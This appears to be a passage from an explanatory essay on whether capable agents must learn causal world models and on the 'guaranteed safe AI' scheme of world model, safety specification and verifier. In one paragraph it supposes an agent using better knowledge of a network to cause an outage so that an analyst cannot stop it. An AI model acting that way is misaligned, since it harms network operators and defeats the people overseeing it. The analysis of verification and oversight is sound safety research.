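A small example shows how decisions can reveal a causal effect. Suppose unpatched software makes malware more likely, isolating a server costs 1, and leaving an infected server connected costs 1,000. We tell an agent with no other information that the server's software is unpatched with probability p, and that otherwise somebody has removed any malware. Isolation is worthwhile if

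p × P(malware | do(unpatched)) × 1,000 > 1.

If an optimal agent starts isolating the server at p = 1%, unpatched software must lead to malware 10% of the time. The proof combines many such switching points.

The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves, and that the decision not affect the variables that determine the utility. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the best by at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model. The model's error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model may omit weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

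Later results relax the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, as a response agent's do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. If the agent achieves every goal of up to n successive steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

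|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

That proof covers only deterministic agents that observe everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent perform well on average.

These theorems concern the world's actual causal structure and what an agent must have learned about it. They do not show that the agent's model matches the designer's graph, or that either one restricts what the agent does. In the example, an agent with a better model than its designers have might well know that large queries overload the link. It could use that knowledge to avoid outages if they reduced its reward or, if they did not, to cause an outage when the analyst would otherwise have stopped it. Richens and colleagues point out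 that their theorem proves that the policy contains a model but does not show how the agent uses it.

A design team could still use the results to check its graph, by reconstructing the agent's model from its choices and looking for paths that the graph lacks. Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models this way in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, even though their agents failed completely at some goals. But the reconstruction can miss rare or untested failures, which are often the ones a safety limit is meant to prevent. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.007 for a transition with probability 0.001, nearly seven times the probability itself. Nayebi adds that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states that its tasks never test.

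### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to check outcomes rather than actions. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts beside the AI itself:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

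For the response agent, the world model would include the hosts, the links and their capacities, and the specification might limit the probability of a network outage to one in a million per day. The verifier would reject the query to 10,000 hosts even though every step is permitted. The AI can remain a black box because the proof can be about its outputs rather than its inner workings.

How well the limits bound the agent then depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, causal models fully audited by human experts are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics are at level 4. A causal graph that an algorithm learned from logs, without a full audit, falls short of level 3.

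Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model adequately. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but a useful guarantee over many steps requires a very small ε. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety is 82% after 200 steps and almost zero after 10,000. A 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million, and someone has to justify that figure for conditions the system has not yet encountered.

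Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. The theorem from Richens and colleagues supports this, and they suggest extracting the model from the agent and using it to make the agent safer. But this reply applies only to harm that takes skill. The agent that overloaded the link didn't need to understand the network, so its success at collecting evidence doesn't show that anyone has an adequate model of the link.

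Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to check. A reviewer who read "evidence collection puts no load on the network" would probably object, but would be less likely to notice a variable missing from the model.

Work published in 2026 leaves the dispute open. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for the optimistic side. It points to methods that learn models with a measurable error and to others that guarantee safe improvements to a policy, but it presents the combination as a vision for the next generation of agents. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) is more pessimistic about raw data, and describes learning robust causal structure from correlated,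 low-level sensors with few interventions as "practically intractable". A correct causal graph did limit the spread of errors when agents could observe only part of their surroundings, though it made no direct difference when they could observe everything. Yu's October 2026 survey of 163 works still lists the measurements that researchers need to connect a model's behaviour with safety in operation.

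Some parts of the world are easier to model adequately than others. A company owns its network links and knows their capacity, so its engineers could audit a model of network load and prove a limit on that load. They cannot predict analysts or intruders nearly as well. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The agent's plan would then have to be safe whether or not an analyst stepped in. If the range also included everything a skilled intruder might do, few useful plans would pass.
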